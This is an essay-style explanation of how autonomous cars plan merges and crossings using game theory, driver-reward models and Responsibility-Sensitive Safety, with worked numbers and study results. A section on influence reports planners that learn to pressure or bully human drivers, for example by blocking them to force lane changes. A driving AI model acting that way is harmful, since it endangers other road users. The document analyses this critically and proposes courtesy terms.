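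The car can do better than rely on a city's average by watching how the driver reacts. Suppose it indicates and moves towards the lane line, and 80% of drivers who will yield ease off within a second, compared with 10% of those who won't. In the second city, a driver who eases off then has a 92% chance of yielding, while one who doesn't has a 25% chance. If the car merges only when the driver eases off, its average penalty falls from 1 to 0.68. In the first city, it falls from 0.5 to 0.32.

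So far p has been a fixed fact about the driver that the car can only estimate. But the car's movements can also change what the driver decides to do.

### Planning for the driver's response

In interaction-aware planning, a car chooses an action while predicting how others will change theirs in response. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, set this up as one problem inside another. Let x be the current positions and speeds, a the car's planned steering and acceleration over the next few seconds, and b the other driver's. Each has a reward function, a formula that scores how well things turn out for them. The car chooses

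a* = the a that maximises R_car(x, a, b*(x, a))

where

b*(x, a) = the b that maximises R_driver(x, a, b)

To score any plan, the car has to work out the driver's best response to it. Game theorists call this a leader–follower or Stackelberg game. In a full two-player game, the driver would also be trying to influence the car, and neither would know exactly what the other wanted. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) uses the leader–follower version because the full game takes too much computing and people don't solve such games in everyday tasks. This simpler version assumes the driver can anticipate the car's movements over a short period and respond to them. The car carries out only the first step of its plan, then solves the problem again with new observations.

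A toy example shows the difference this makes. Let a be how far the car moves towards the next lane and b how much the driver there slows down. The driver dislikes slowing down and being crowded, so R_driver = −b² − (a − b)². The car's reward rises with the room the driver makes and falls as the car moves over, so R_car = 2b − a²/2.

The driver's best response is b = a/2. Substituting this into the car's reward gives a − a²/2, which is highest at a = 1, so the car moves over and the driver slows by 0.5. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle assumes b stays at 0 whatever the car does. It would calculate the reward as −a²/2, which is highest at a = 0, so the car would stay in its lane and the driver would not make room.

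In a real problem, a and b are long lists of numbers and b* has no simple formula. But to improve its plan step by step, the car needs only the rate at which the driver's response changes with the plan. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_driver with respect to b is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

db*/da = −(∂²R_driver/∂b²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_driver/∂a∂b

In the toy example this is −(1/−4) × 2, or 1/2, which matches b = a/2. With this shortcut, the car can plan in close to real time.

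### Learning what drivers want

The car can't observe the driver's reward function, so researchers estimate it from recorded driving. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour, whereas here the behaviour comes first. Sadigh wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features: distance from the edges of the road and the middle of the lane, speed compared with the limit, heading, and closeness to other cars. The method assumes that a driver is more likely to take actions with a higher reward, in the proportion

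P(b) ∝ exp(R_driver(x, a, b))

It then finds the weights that make the recorded driving most likely. If someone often gives up speed to keep their distance, the weight on distance comes out high. The recordings came from one person in a simulator.

To test whether the resulting plans would influence people, the researchers had ten licensed drivers use a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They compared a car with an ordinary reward to one that was also rewarded for affecting the participant in a particular way. The second car merged in front of participants to slow them down, straddled two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that they would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres by hand. All three had statistically significant effects in the intended direction, though participants did not respond exactly as the model predicted.

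The study is good evidence that a car can use a rough model of one driver to influence other drivers. It is weaker evidence about safe merging, because it measured changes in speed, position and order, with one participant at a time and no real danger. An example on the Sadigh and colleagues poster shows the same planner changing how a car merges. A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while one that anticipates the driver's braking merges ahead. Merging ahead saves time, but it is safe only if the driver brakes.

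### Social value orientation

A single set of weights can't capture the difference between drivers who make room and drivers who close the gap. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, added a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which expresses as an angle how much weight someone gives another's outcome relative to their own. If r₁ is the driver's own reward, r₂ the other driver's and φ the angle, the driver maximises

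cos(φ) × r₁ + sin(φ) × r₂

A driver with an angle φ of 0° is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° they are prosocial and count both drivers' rewards equally, at 90° they are altruistic and count only the other's, and at −45° they are competitive and gain from the other's loss. If making room lowers a driver's reward by 1 and raises the merging car's by 2, the driver will make room when 2 × sin(φ) is greater than cos(φ), which means when φ is above about 27°.

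To estimate the angle, the car calculates how the driver would move at each of many possible angles and compares these paths with the one the driver takes. It then solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody can do better by changing only their own plan. Unlike in the leader–follower game, neither side commits to a plan first.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. Their baseline predicted each driver's path by treating the other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Compared with this baseline, modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers reduced the error by 5%, giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting drivers differ in how much they care about each other, and letting that change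 during the merge.

The changes make it harder to see the angle as a personality trait. In one merge, the driver behind the gap was egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial by five seconds as they dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car had merged. The estimate may largely describe what the driver is doing at that moment. It is also unreliable until the two cars begin to affect each other. In a simulated merge, it became accurate only as the merging car neared the end of its lane, when there was less time to use it.

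*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) objects that some rewards can't be split into one driver's and the other's, since both benefit from avoiding a collision. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making*, think it unfair to judge drivers as egoists or altruists from their movements, because someone may have a good reason to hurry. They prefer to count how often a driver violates others' right of way. Their objection matters less if a car uses the angle only to predict the next few seconds, since the gap may be about to close whether the other driver is selfish or on an urgent trip.

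### When the model of the driver is wrong

If a planner treats drivers as obstacles and underestimates their willingness to yield, the car loses time, but if an interaction-aware planner overestimates it, the car may pull out in front of someone who doesn't brake. This second planner searches for plans that score well according to its model, so it tends to favour those where the model overestimates how readily drivers will yield. The model's predictions can therefore be accurate on average but badly wrong in the cases where the car decides to merge.

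The driver may be looking at a phone. They may also be trying to influence the merging car, a possibility the leader–follower model leaves out. For example, they could speed up towards a gap to tell the car to stay back. In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) criticise planners that assume people only respond, and game-theoretic models that assume people are rational and don't communicate.

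Their alternative model is closer to how people describe driving. Each driver has a plan and forms a belief about the other's intentions from how the other car moves. They change the plan when the risk of a collision feels too high, and gradually return to normal driving once it has felt low for a while. The researchers compared this model with nine pairs of people in linked simulators, where the cars started on a collision course and neither had right of way. The model reproduced who went first, the gaps they left and how they changed speed. People collided in 28 of 990 trials, and the model's simulated drivers in 29. Drivers who are watching each other still sometimes collide, so a car can't assume that an attentive driver will always prevent it.

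Developers can look for dangerous errors before release. Sadigh describes a method that lets the driver depart from the learned reward function by a limited amount and searches for actions within that limit that would cause a crash. If it finds any, the plan depends on the model being more accurate than the limit allows. Otherwise, the plan is safe, but only against departures within that limit.

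### Lowering confidence after a surprise

A car can also check its model against the driver in front of it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, add a number β to the formula for how people choose:

P(b) ∝ exp(β × value of b)

When β is high, the model predicts that people will nearly always take the action it rates highest. When β is zero, it treats every action as equally likely. The robot keeps a probability for each possible β and updates these whenever the person acts. If someone keeps doing things to which the model gave a low probability, low values of β become more probable and the predictions spread out. The robot then leaves more room, whatever the reason for the person's odd behaviour. The researchers demonstrated this with a small drone flying around a walking person.

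For a merge, suppose the driver values yielding at 1 and keeping speed at 0. The model predicts a 95% chance of yielding at β = 3 and a 50% chance at β = 0. If the car initially assigns 80% probability to β = 3 and 20% to β = 0, its overall estimate of p is 0.86, just enough to make the attempt worthwhile at the invented costs.

Then the driver has an opportunity to ease off and doesn't. The probability of this was 5% if β = 3 and 50% if β = 0, so the belief in β = 3 drops from 80% to about 28%. The estimate of p falls to 0.62, so this single observation changes the decision, and the car should wait.

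Widening the predictions when drivers surprise the model protects the car only if the surprise comes before the car has committed to merging. It can also bring back the freezing problem, because a car surrounded by drivers its model predicts badly will have wide, overlapping predictions and may find no way through. Updating the predictions quickly enough is also difficult, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration to speed this up. Some developers prefer fixed worst-case assumptions about other drivers, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, because these don't require estimating a driver's intentions.

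### Keeping an escape route

A contingency plan has a first part that the car will carry out in any case, followed by different endings for different responses. In a merge, the car could indicate and move towards the lane line, then go in if the driver makes room or return to the middle of its own lane if they don't. The planner chooses the first part, u, to minimise

cost of u + p × cost of merging after u + (1 − p) × cost of backing out after u

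and rejects any u that leaves no safe way out. Even a driver whom the model considers almost certain to yield can't force the car into a crash by refusing, provided the way out really is safe.

Backing out reduces the penalty for a failed attempt, so attempts are worthwhile at lower values of p. If the penalty falls from 5 to 1.5, the threshold for p falls from 0.8 to a third. An attempt then has an expected penalty of 0.15 in the first invented city and 0.6 in the second, so it is better than waiting in both. The car no longer needs a precise estimate of local habits, only some confidence that p isn't very low.

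A car can give up a merge only while it has room to stop. A car doing 50 mph and braking at 10 feet per second squared needs about 270 feet. If the other driver's response is still uncertain when the car is 270 feet from the end of the merging lane, the car has to give up the merge or accept harder braking later. Stopping there is also a poor option if another car is close behind and its driver expects both cars to merge. A plan that protects the car from one driver may depend on another reacting well, so the planner has to check the vehicle behind as well as the one beside it.

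The car can also use the first part of its plan to test the driver. In Sadigh's version, the car receives an extra reward for reducing its uncertainty about whether the driver is attentive. It nudges into the next lane, then completes the merge if the driver reacts and goes back if they seem distracted. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) found in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that probing drivers revealed much more about them than watching them passively. By 2015, Google's cars were doing something similar at four-way stops, inching forward to show that they were going next.

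### Results with traffic that responds

Drivers in recorded traffic can't make room for a car that wasn't there, so a merging system needs a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. Wang and colleagues ran one in 2025 in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their system infers what other drivers intend, estimates whether its own actions would violate their right of way, and uses both to learn a driving policy. In simulation, allowing for other drivers let the car keep a larger gap without slowing down. The smallest time gap to other vehicles increased by 41.8% and average speed by 2.5%, while average acceleration fell by 23.5%.

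Simulated drivers may yield more readily than real ones, and a policy trained among them could learn to rely on that. Success in one type of simulation can also be misleading. Autoware.Universe passed its cut-in tests but crashed often in simulated town traffic. A car that merges well only when drivers yield about 90% of the time is not ready for a city where they yield 60% of the time, so a developer should vary how often the simulated drivers yield, from nearly always to hardly ever, and include some who start to make room and then change their minds.

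On real roads, the developer should record the car's estimate of p before each attempt and compare it with what the driver did. If drivers yield in only 70% of the attempts for which the estimate was 0.9, the model overestimates how often they yield. The car would also need to record the merges it declined, or the comparison would leave out merges it could have made.

### Influence and bullying

A car that plans for people's reactions can learn to pressure them. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulated car that first tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If that speed is above a cutoff, set at 23 metres per second (51 mph) in the example, the car slows down beside a gap in the next lane to block the driver, who then changes lanes. The researchers present this as helping a fast driver into the widest gap, but a real driver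 might well see it as bullying.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that cars are becoming more aggressive as researchers adopt game-theoretic planning. The toy example shows why. At a = 1, the car gains 0.5 and the driver loses the same amount. The planner does not weigh that loss against the car's gain, because it uses the driver's reward only to predict what the driver will do.

To remedy this, the paper adds courtesy to the car's reward by penalising the car for the inconvenience it causes. In the toy example, the driver loses a²/2 when the car moves over by a. If the car counts that loss as heavily as its own, it moves over by only 0.5. Its gain falls to 0.375 and the driver's loss falls to 0.125, which leaves a combined gain of 0.25. Weighting the two equally is the same as giving the car a social value orientation of 45°.

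In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh defends influence as more efficient and, in many settings, safer. Some influence is also unavoidable. A car that waits at the end of a merging lane affects everyone behind it, and human drivers ask each other for room all the time. I think the important question is whether the other driver can safely refuse. They can if the car edges towards the line and goes back when they keep their speed, but not if it brakes in front of them so that they must change lanes or hit it. Braking like this can also surprise drivers and lead to a rear-end collision.

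If a car always backs out of a merge, drivers may learn to close the gap on it, much as pedestrians may exploit a car that always yields. If a fleet never backed out, p would probably rise, but partly because drivers were afraid of the cars. A developer who judged merging only by how often people yielded would count that as an improvement. The tests should therefore also record how hard the driver behind had to brake, and how often drivers yielded only after the car had left them no other safe choice.

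## Pedestrians facing cars that always yield

A pedestrian who steps in front of a moving car risks being killed, whereas a driver who closes the gap on a merging car risks a dented door. Most pedestrians therefore wait until they are fairly sure a driver will let them cross. If they learn that driverless cars always stop, they have much less reason to wait.

### Chicken at the crossing

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analysed this problem as a game of chicken. In the original game, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the car each benefit from going first, but the outcome is worst for both if neither gives way.

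*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) illustrates the argument with simple payoffs. Each side gets 1 for going and −1 for giving way, and the paper's calculation implies about −1,000 for a crash. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Car stops | Car drives on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

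Either the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. Both outcomes are stable, because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Local convention determines which one people expect. In Manhattan, pedestrians often insist on their right of way and drivers usually slow down for them, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*. In many other American cities, pedestrians let drivers go first, even at crosswalks where the law gives the pedestrian priority.

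Human drivers are unreliable enough to keep that second convention going. If 1% of them would fail to stop, crossing has an expected payoff of 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so waiting, at −1, is much better. Crossing is better only if the chance that the car stops is above 99.8%. A driverless car that always stops meets that condition, so the pedestrian gets 1 for crossing and −1 for waiting. Millard-Ball (2016) writes in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than lose, which these cars can't do.

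The argument holds only if the car has room to stop. At 25 mph, a car braking at 10 feet per second squared needs about 67 feet, and someone who steps out closer than that is relying on harder braking, which may surprise the driver behind. Pedestrians' choices also depend on whether they can tell which cars are driverless. Those who can may step out in front of the first one they meet. For those who can't, if 1% of human drivers fail to stop, crossing is the better choice only once about 80% of cars are driverless.

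The habit of waiting could then decay, since it lasts only while people expect cars to keep going. Şahin and colleagues call this norm erosion and point out that it harms everyone, because people have to negotiate encounters that a shared expectation used to settle. Pedestrians could also be hurt, because someone used to stepping out in front of driverless cars may do the same in front of a human driver who is looking at a phone.

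### Whether people take advantage

In surveys, people tend to say they would be more willing to cross in front of automated cars than human-driven ones. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2022 study of 493 people in Australia that found this. For the paper's own survey, 603 people watched virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in a convoy. Those who trusted the trucks more saw less risk in crossing, and perceived risk had the strongest influence on which gaps people accepted. Drivers may react to cautious cars in the same way. One passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said other cars "dare to cut in front of it", which made the robotaxi brake hard.

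Simulator studies give mixed results. Şahin and colleagues had 36 people deliver virtual pizzas across a busy street. Participants could step out during a gap of about three seconds between two waves of traffic, or wait for the second wave to pass. An automated car leading the second wave always stopped for them, but if a human-driven car led it, they could gesture for the driver to stop, which worked half the time.

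Participants crossed in 71.4% of the trials with an automated car and 57.4% of those with a human-driven one. In about half of the crossings in front of human drivers, the driver had first agreed to stop. The researchers conclude that the difference came largely from the lower risk of a crash rather than from automation itself, as one would expect from Millard-Ball's argument. But the participants had practised with an automated car that stopped for them, and they risked only points and a small bonus.

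Other simulator studies have found more hesitation. Şahin and colleagues cite one with 180 people in which automated cars were among the factors that made pedestrians wait longer. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) found no consensus on whether people cross differently in front of automated cars. It cites a real-world study in which pedestrians felt less comfortable crossing in front of a "Wizard of Oz" car, which looks driverless but has a hidden driver.

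These results don't necessarily conflict, because the cars behaved differently. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that in 22 of the scenarios it covered (71%), the car could either yield or drive on, so a cautious pedestrian had good reason to wait. People may hesitate in front of an unfamiliar car and take advantage of it once they have learned that it always stops. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a virtual-reality study with 30 people, fits this explanation. The car's driving style affected how much participants trusted it, and their trust correlated strongly with how long they spent jaywalking.

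On real streets, some people do exploit or harass these cars. Şahin and colleagues describe another Wizard of Oz study in which people obstructed the car, with motives ranging from playful curiosity to aggression, and some stepped in front of it on purpose. Some companies have tested unmarked cars to avoid such bullying. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) cites a video analysis of automated vehicles to support the claim that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front.

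Drivers may also behave differently around automated cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites road data showing that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, though other researchers have proposed different explanations for the pattern. Following closely makes a sudden stop for a pedestrian more dangerous, though it isn't the same as exploiting the car.

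Incidents like these don't show how common the behaviour is, since people also step out in front of human drivers. A better test would count how often pedestrians force driverless and human-driven cars to brake at the same crossings, and repeat the count as the driverless fleet grows.

### The Tsinghua experiment

If always yielding invites exploitation, a car needs some other way to settle who goes first. In July 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported an attempt to learn one from human play in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*. They had 96 adults play a computer game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point along two straight paths at right angles. Players used the plus and minus keys to speed up or slow down and could not steer. Each game lasted about six seconds.

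Each participant played 72 games against other people and 36 against a simple program, without knowing which was which. The games between people totalled 3,456. Both players started a game with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second they spent changing speed. Whoever crossed first gained another 50. A collision left the pedestrian with a final score of −150 and the vehicle with −100.

The scoring rewards players for settling early who goes first. If the vehicle accelerates for one second and goes first while the pedestrian keeps a steady speed, they finish with about 83 and 50 points, a total of 133. If they collide, the total is −250.

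Yang and colleagues then tested five language models on 6,924 moments from the recorded games. At each moment, a model took over one player for two seconds and chose a new target speed every half-second, while the other player moved as recorded. A neural network trained on the human games estimated the chances of a collision and of the model's player going first.

When given only a description of the game, four of the five models created a higher collision risk than people did. Of these four, only Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite went first more often than people; DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick did not. GPT-5.4-Mini lowered the risk but also went first less often. The researchers chose light, fast models, so these results may not apply to the strongest ones.

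Asking the models to predict the other player's next move before choosing a speed did not significantly change the risk. Telling them to fear a collision more than they wanted to win reduced collisions, but the models then yielded too often. Millard-Ball describes the same choice between a car that might hit someone and one that everybody can push in front of.

### Three principles from successful games

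Yang and colleagues sorted the human games by the two players' combined score and compared the best with the worst to find out what good players did. In the best games, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through, whereas neither gave way in the collisions. The researchers drew three principles from the comparison.

The first is that the outcome should become predictable early. At each moment, the neural network gave a probability p to each of three outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. The researchers measured the uncertainty as entropy,

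h = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where the sum runs over the three outcomes. If all three are equally likely, h is 1.58. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, h is 0.57. Adding up h over the length of the game gives a total that stayed below about 5.27 in the best games. A higher total means that the players are still deadlocked, and the prompt tells the model to break the deadlock by acting decisively.

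The second is that the players' willingness to yield should be complementary. Yang and colleagues measured this willingness with social value orientation, an angle from 0° (pressing ahead) to 90° (giving way) that researchers have also used for merging drivers. They calculated it from how far and how fast each player had moved, so it describes driving style more than motives. In good games, the two angles added up to about 90°. However, two angles of 45° also add up to 90°, even though neither player has given way, so this measure should be used with the other two.

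The third principle is to recognise who has the advantage. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds and recorded who crossed first. The player with a head start usually crossed first. From equal starts, the vehicle did so more often, which they attribute to its smaller collision penalty. In their prompt, they therefore instruct a model to accelerate at the start if it is ahead. Later in the game, they allow a vehicle to be more assertive and instruct a pedestrian to be more willing to yield.

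When the prompt included all three principles, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a lower collision risk than people while going first about as often. Doubao went first more often without raising the risk, and GPT became less timid. But this prompt also gave the models running figures for entropy and yielding that the other prompts left out. The entropy figures came from the same neural network that estimated the collision risk, so the models had help from the network used to evaluate them.

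### The live test

Yang and colleagues kept the first test to two seconds at a time because recorded players can't react. They also ran a live test with 24 new participants. The language models were too slow to play in real time, so they trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each of the four prompts. Each participant played 18 games against each network and believed that some of the opponents were human.

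The network trained on the three principles did best. Together, the network and its human partner scored nearly four times as high as with the baseline prompt, and 43% higher than the average for human pairs in the original experiment. Its partners averaged 68 points, more than with any other version. The published percentages imply that the network itself averaged about 52, so its success did not leave people worse off.

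The fourfold gain is mostly due to how badly the baseline played. The combined score was only 12% higher than with the risk-averse version. By the same figures, the risk-averse version must have outscored human pairs by about 28%, so giving way often lowered the score only a little in this game.

Further tests suggest that the principles themselves helped. Networks trained to imitate human players did worse than the one trained on the principles. The network that learned only from the best games did particularly badly, apparently because it had never seen a player recover from a bad start. Among agents trained by trial and error, one rewarded only for its own score settled at a collision probability of about 15%, while one also rewarded for following the principles and for the pair's combined gain settled at about 5%.

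### What carries over to streets

Players who risk losing 150 points behave differently from pedestrians who risk serious injury. If we ignore the penalty for changing speed, a pedestrian in the Tsinghua game gains by pressing ahead whenever the chance of a collision is below 20%. With Şahin and colleagues' payoffs, the limit is 0.2%. The Tsinghua game therefore encourages risks that hardly anyone would take on a street, and beating human pairs at it doesn't mean that a car would drive more safely than people.

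The experiment also can't show whether the principles prevent exploitation, because the Tsinghua participants didn't know who they were playing and met the different versions in mixed order. Millard-Ball's pedestrian, by contrast, recognises a driverless car and knows what it will do. The risk-averse network might have done much worse if people had played it a hundred times and known which network it was.

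Recognising advantage is the hardest principle to transfer. The prompt lets the vehicle press ahead because it loses less in a collision. On a street, that would mean a car pushing in front of pedestrians because they would be the ones hurt, often where the law gives them priority. A developer could still give the car a rule for who goes first by basing priority on the law and on who will reach the crossing first. The software needs such a rule when two copies of it meet, since otherwise both may go or both may wait. In the experiment, networks without this third principle scored lower when they played against themselves.

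The advice to make the outcome clear early carries over best, because it doesn't depend on points or penalties. A car that will give way can slow down well before the crossing, so the pedestrian doesn't have to guess. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* notes that this can also save time, because the car may be able to speed up again without stopping.

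### Enforcement, street design and assertive cars

Millard-Ball expected cities to respond. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three possible futures from the paper: pedestrians take over city centres, governments restrain them with fines and fences, or people keep driving themselves because driverless cars are too slow.

Some experimental evidence supports enforcement. In the pizza game, a police officer beside the road made people less likely to step out in front of either kind of car, although those who were caught lost only the points for that delivery. A real city can't put an officer at every crossing. If the police catch one offender in 100, a fine deters people only if it is more than 100 times what they gain by stepping out. Enforcement also doesn't, and shouldn't, stop people from crossing where they have priority.

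Fences and fewer crosswalks would keep traffic moving but make walking slower and less pleasant. Millard-Ball also offers the opposite approach, in which planners give central streets to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge. The delay to cars then gives people a reason to walk. Game theory can't settle whether pedestrians are exploiting the cars or using streets that ought to be theirs, because that is partly a political question.

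A third reply is to make the car less predictable, so that pedestrians can't be sure it will stop. With the payoffs in the table, refusing to stop one time in 500 would be enough to make waiting the better choice. But the threat works only if the car would actually drive on, and a pedestrian who misjudged it could die. With a milder threat, the car would have to refuse more often. If it only passed uncomfortably close, and the pedestrian's loss was 9 instead of 1,000, it would have to refuse to stop one time in five.

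Soni and Fox tried this kind of assertiveness with a real vehicle that carried a passenger and moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. When the vehicle and a pedestrian were due to reach the same point at the same time, it chose at random between full and half speed, with probabilities set by a model of the game of chicken. Each of the 27 participants crossed 20 times and had to take very small steps to match the vehicle's pace. Participants became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicted, and won 57% of the contested moments. The experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close, so this figure doesn't measure who would win on a street.

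The experiment shows that a vehicle can negotiate in this way, but not that doing so reduces exploitation, because it had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison. Participants behaved as if a collision were no worse than losing about three seconds, probably because they knew the passenger could stop the vehicle. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. This fits Millard-Ball's argument that people push in when they can count on being safe, although here they relied on the passenger, not the vehicle's software.

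A car can yield less readily without threatening anyone. When it has priority and a pedestrian is still on the kerb, it can keep moving slowly enough to stop in time, and stop if someone steps into the road. Pedestrians could then still make the car wait by stepping out, but not by merely leaning forward. In the British consultation on automated driving, most respondents opposed letting cars edge through pedestrians at the risk of injuring someone, so a company that wanted its cars to do this would have little public support.

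## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: writing down what other drivers may do

A car that merges or meets a pedestrian has to estimate what the other person will do, and the estimate can be wrong. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye, instead sets fixed limits on what any other driver may reasonably do, such as how hard the car in front may brake. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced RSS and proved that a car following its rules won't cause a crash as long as everyone else stays within those limits.

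They wanted a proof because they doubted that test driving could show that a car was safe enough. Human driving causes about one death per million hours, and they wanted a rate a thousand times lower. To show that by test driving alone, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, more than 100 times Waymo's driverless total to June 2026, and start again whenever it changed its planning software.

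The proof doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it, and the only way to avoid ever being surrounded is to stay off the road.

### Five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors started from the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turned it into five rules:

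- Do not hit someone from behind. A car must keep far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes hard.
- Do not cut in recklessly. A car moving sideways must leave room for the cars beside and behind it.
- Right of way is given, not taken. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction, if there is room to stop.
- Be careful where visibility is limited. A car must allow for road users it can't see, but may assume that they aren't moving unreasonably fast.
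- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* says that this can justify swerving across lane lines.

For each pair of vehicles, the model defines a safe distance along the road and another sideways. A situation is dangerous when the vehicles are too close in both directions. They must then make a "proper response". A vehicle following another must limit its acceleration during its response time, then brake at no less than a set rate until the distance is safe again or it has stopped.

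The proof starts from the fact that two cars can't collide while the distance between them is safe. When the distance first becomes unsafe, the car behind still has enough room to complete its proper response, because that is how the model defines a safe distance. It therefore restores the distance or stops without touching the car in front, and the same argument applies if the distance becomes unsafe again. If all road users follow all the rules, no collisions can occur, a result the paper calls "utopia".

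A car can check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. This works only if the limits never contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left out of the basic rules any duty to speed up when someone approaches quickly from behind, because a car might then have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the one ahead.

### The minimum following distance

Suppose the car in front (the leader) suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind (the follower) needs a gap of at least

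d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

where v_r is the follower's speed, v_f the leader's speed and ρ the follower's response time. The follower accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes at b or more, while the leader brakes at B or less. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum is zero.

The follower doesn't brake for the first ρ seconds. At its original speed it would cover v_r × ρ in that time, but in the worst case it accelerates, which adds ½ × a × ρ² to the distance and raises its speed to v_r + a × ρ. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v stops in v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/2b. Using the follower's new speed for v gives the third term. The leader moves forward while it brakes, which gives the follower more room, so the formula subtracts the leader's stopping distance.

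In this example, two cars are driving one behind the other at 20 m/s (45 mph). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follower's travel before braking | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 |
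| Follower's braking from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 |
| Leader's braking from 20 m/s | −20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| Minimum gap | | 40.4 |

Suppose that drivers in the area usually leave a gap of 20 metres, or one second. With the other values unchanged, that gap is safe only if the car in front never brakes harder than about 4.4 m/s². The table shows how the required gap depends on this assumption, and how many five-metre cars could pass along a lane each hour if they all kept exactly that gap.

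| Hardest braking assumed for the leader | Minimum gap | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4 m/s² | 20 m | 1.0 s | 2,880 |
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 s | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 s | 1,590 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 3.3 s | 1,020 |

With no limit on how hard the leader may brake, the follower has to treat it as already stopped. If the follower keeps 20 metres and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower could hit it at about 29 mph. Drivers who leave 20 metres usually avoid a crash because leaders seldom brake that hard and most cars can brake harder than 4 m/s².

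A developer can shorten the gap without assuming anything more about other drivers. If the follower could guarantee braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4, it would need only 22.0 metres, even behind a leader that brakes at 8. But drivers behind the follower would then have to cope with harder braking.

### When others cut in

A car that keeps a gap of 40.4 metres where everyone else keeps 20 leaves room for another car to move in. If a five-metre car enters the middle of the gap at the same speed, the follower is left 17.7 metres behind it. The driver who cut in has broken the second rule, but the follower must still get back to a safe distance, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't want it to stay in a dangerous situation, even one that somebody else created.

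The follower restores a safe distance in about a second if it brakes at 4 m/s², or in just over three seconds at 1 m/s². The gap doesn't have to grow back to 40.4 metres, because a slower car needs less room. Gentle braking keeps the car too close to the one ahead for longer but is less likely to surprise the driver behind.

Once the follower is back at 20 m/s with a full gap, it has lost 22.7 metres, or about 1.1 seconds. One cut-in a minute would slow it by only about 2%. The repeated braking may be the more serious problem.

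In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch tested whether safe gaps would make cut-ins a serious problem. They used recordings of 2,442 vehicles on an American boulevard and 6,101 on a highway to calculate how many drivers were too close to stop in time. They then repeated the calculation as if each car were automated, with a response time of 0.3 seconds instead of the two seconds they assumed for people.

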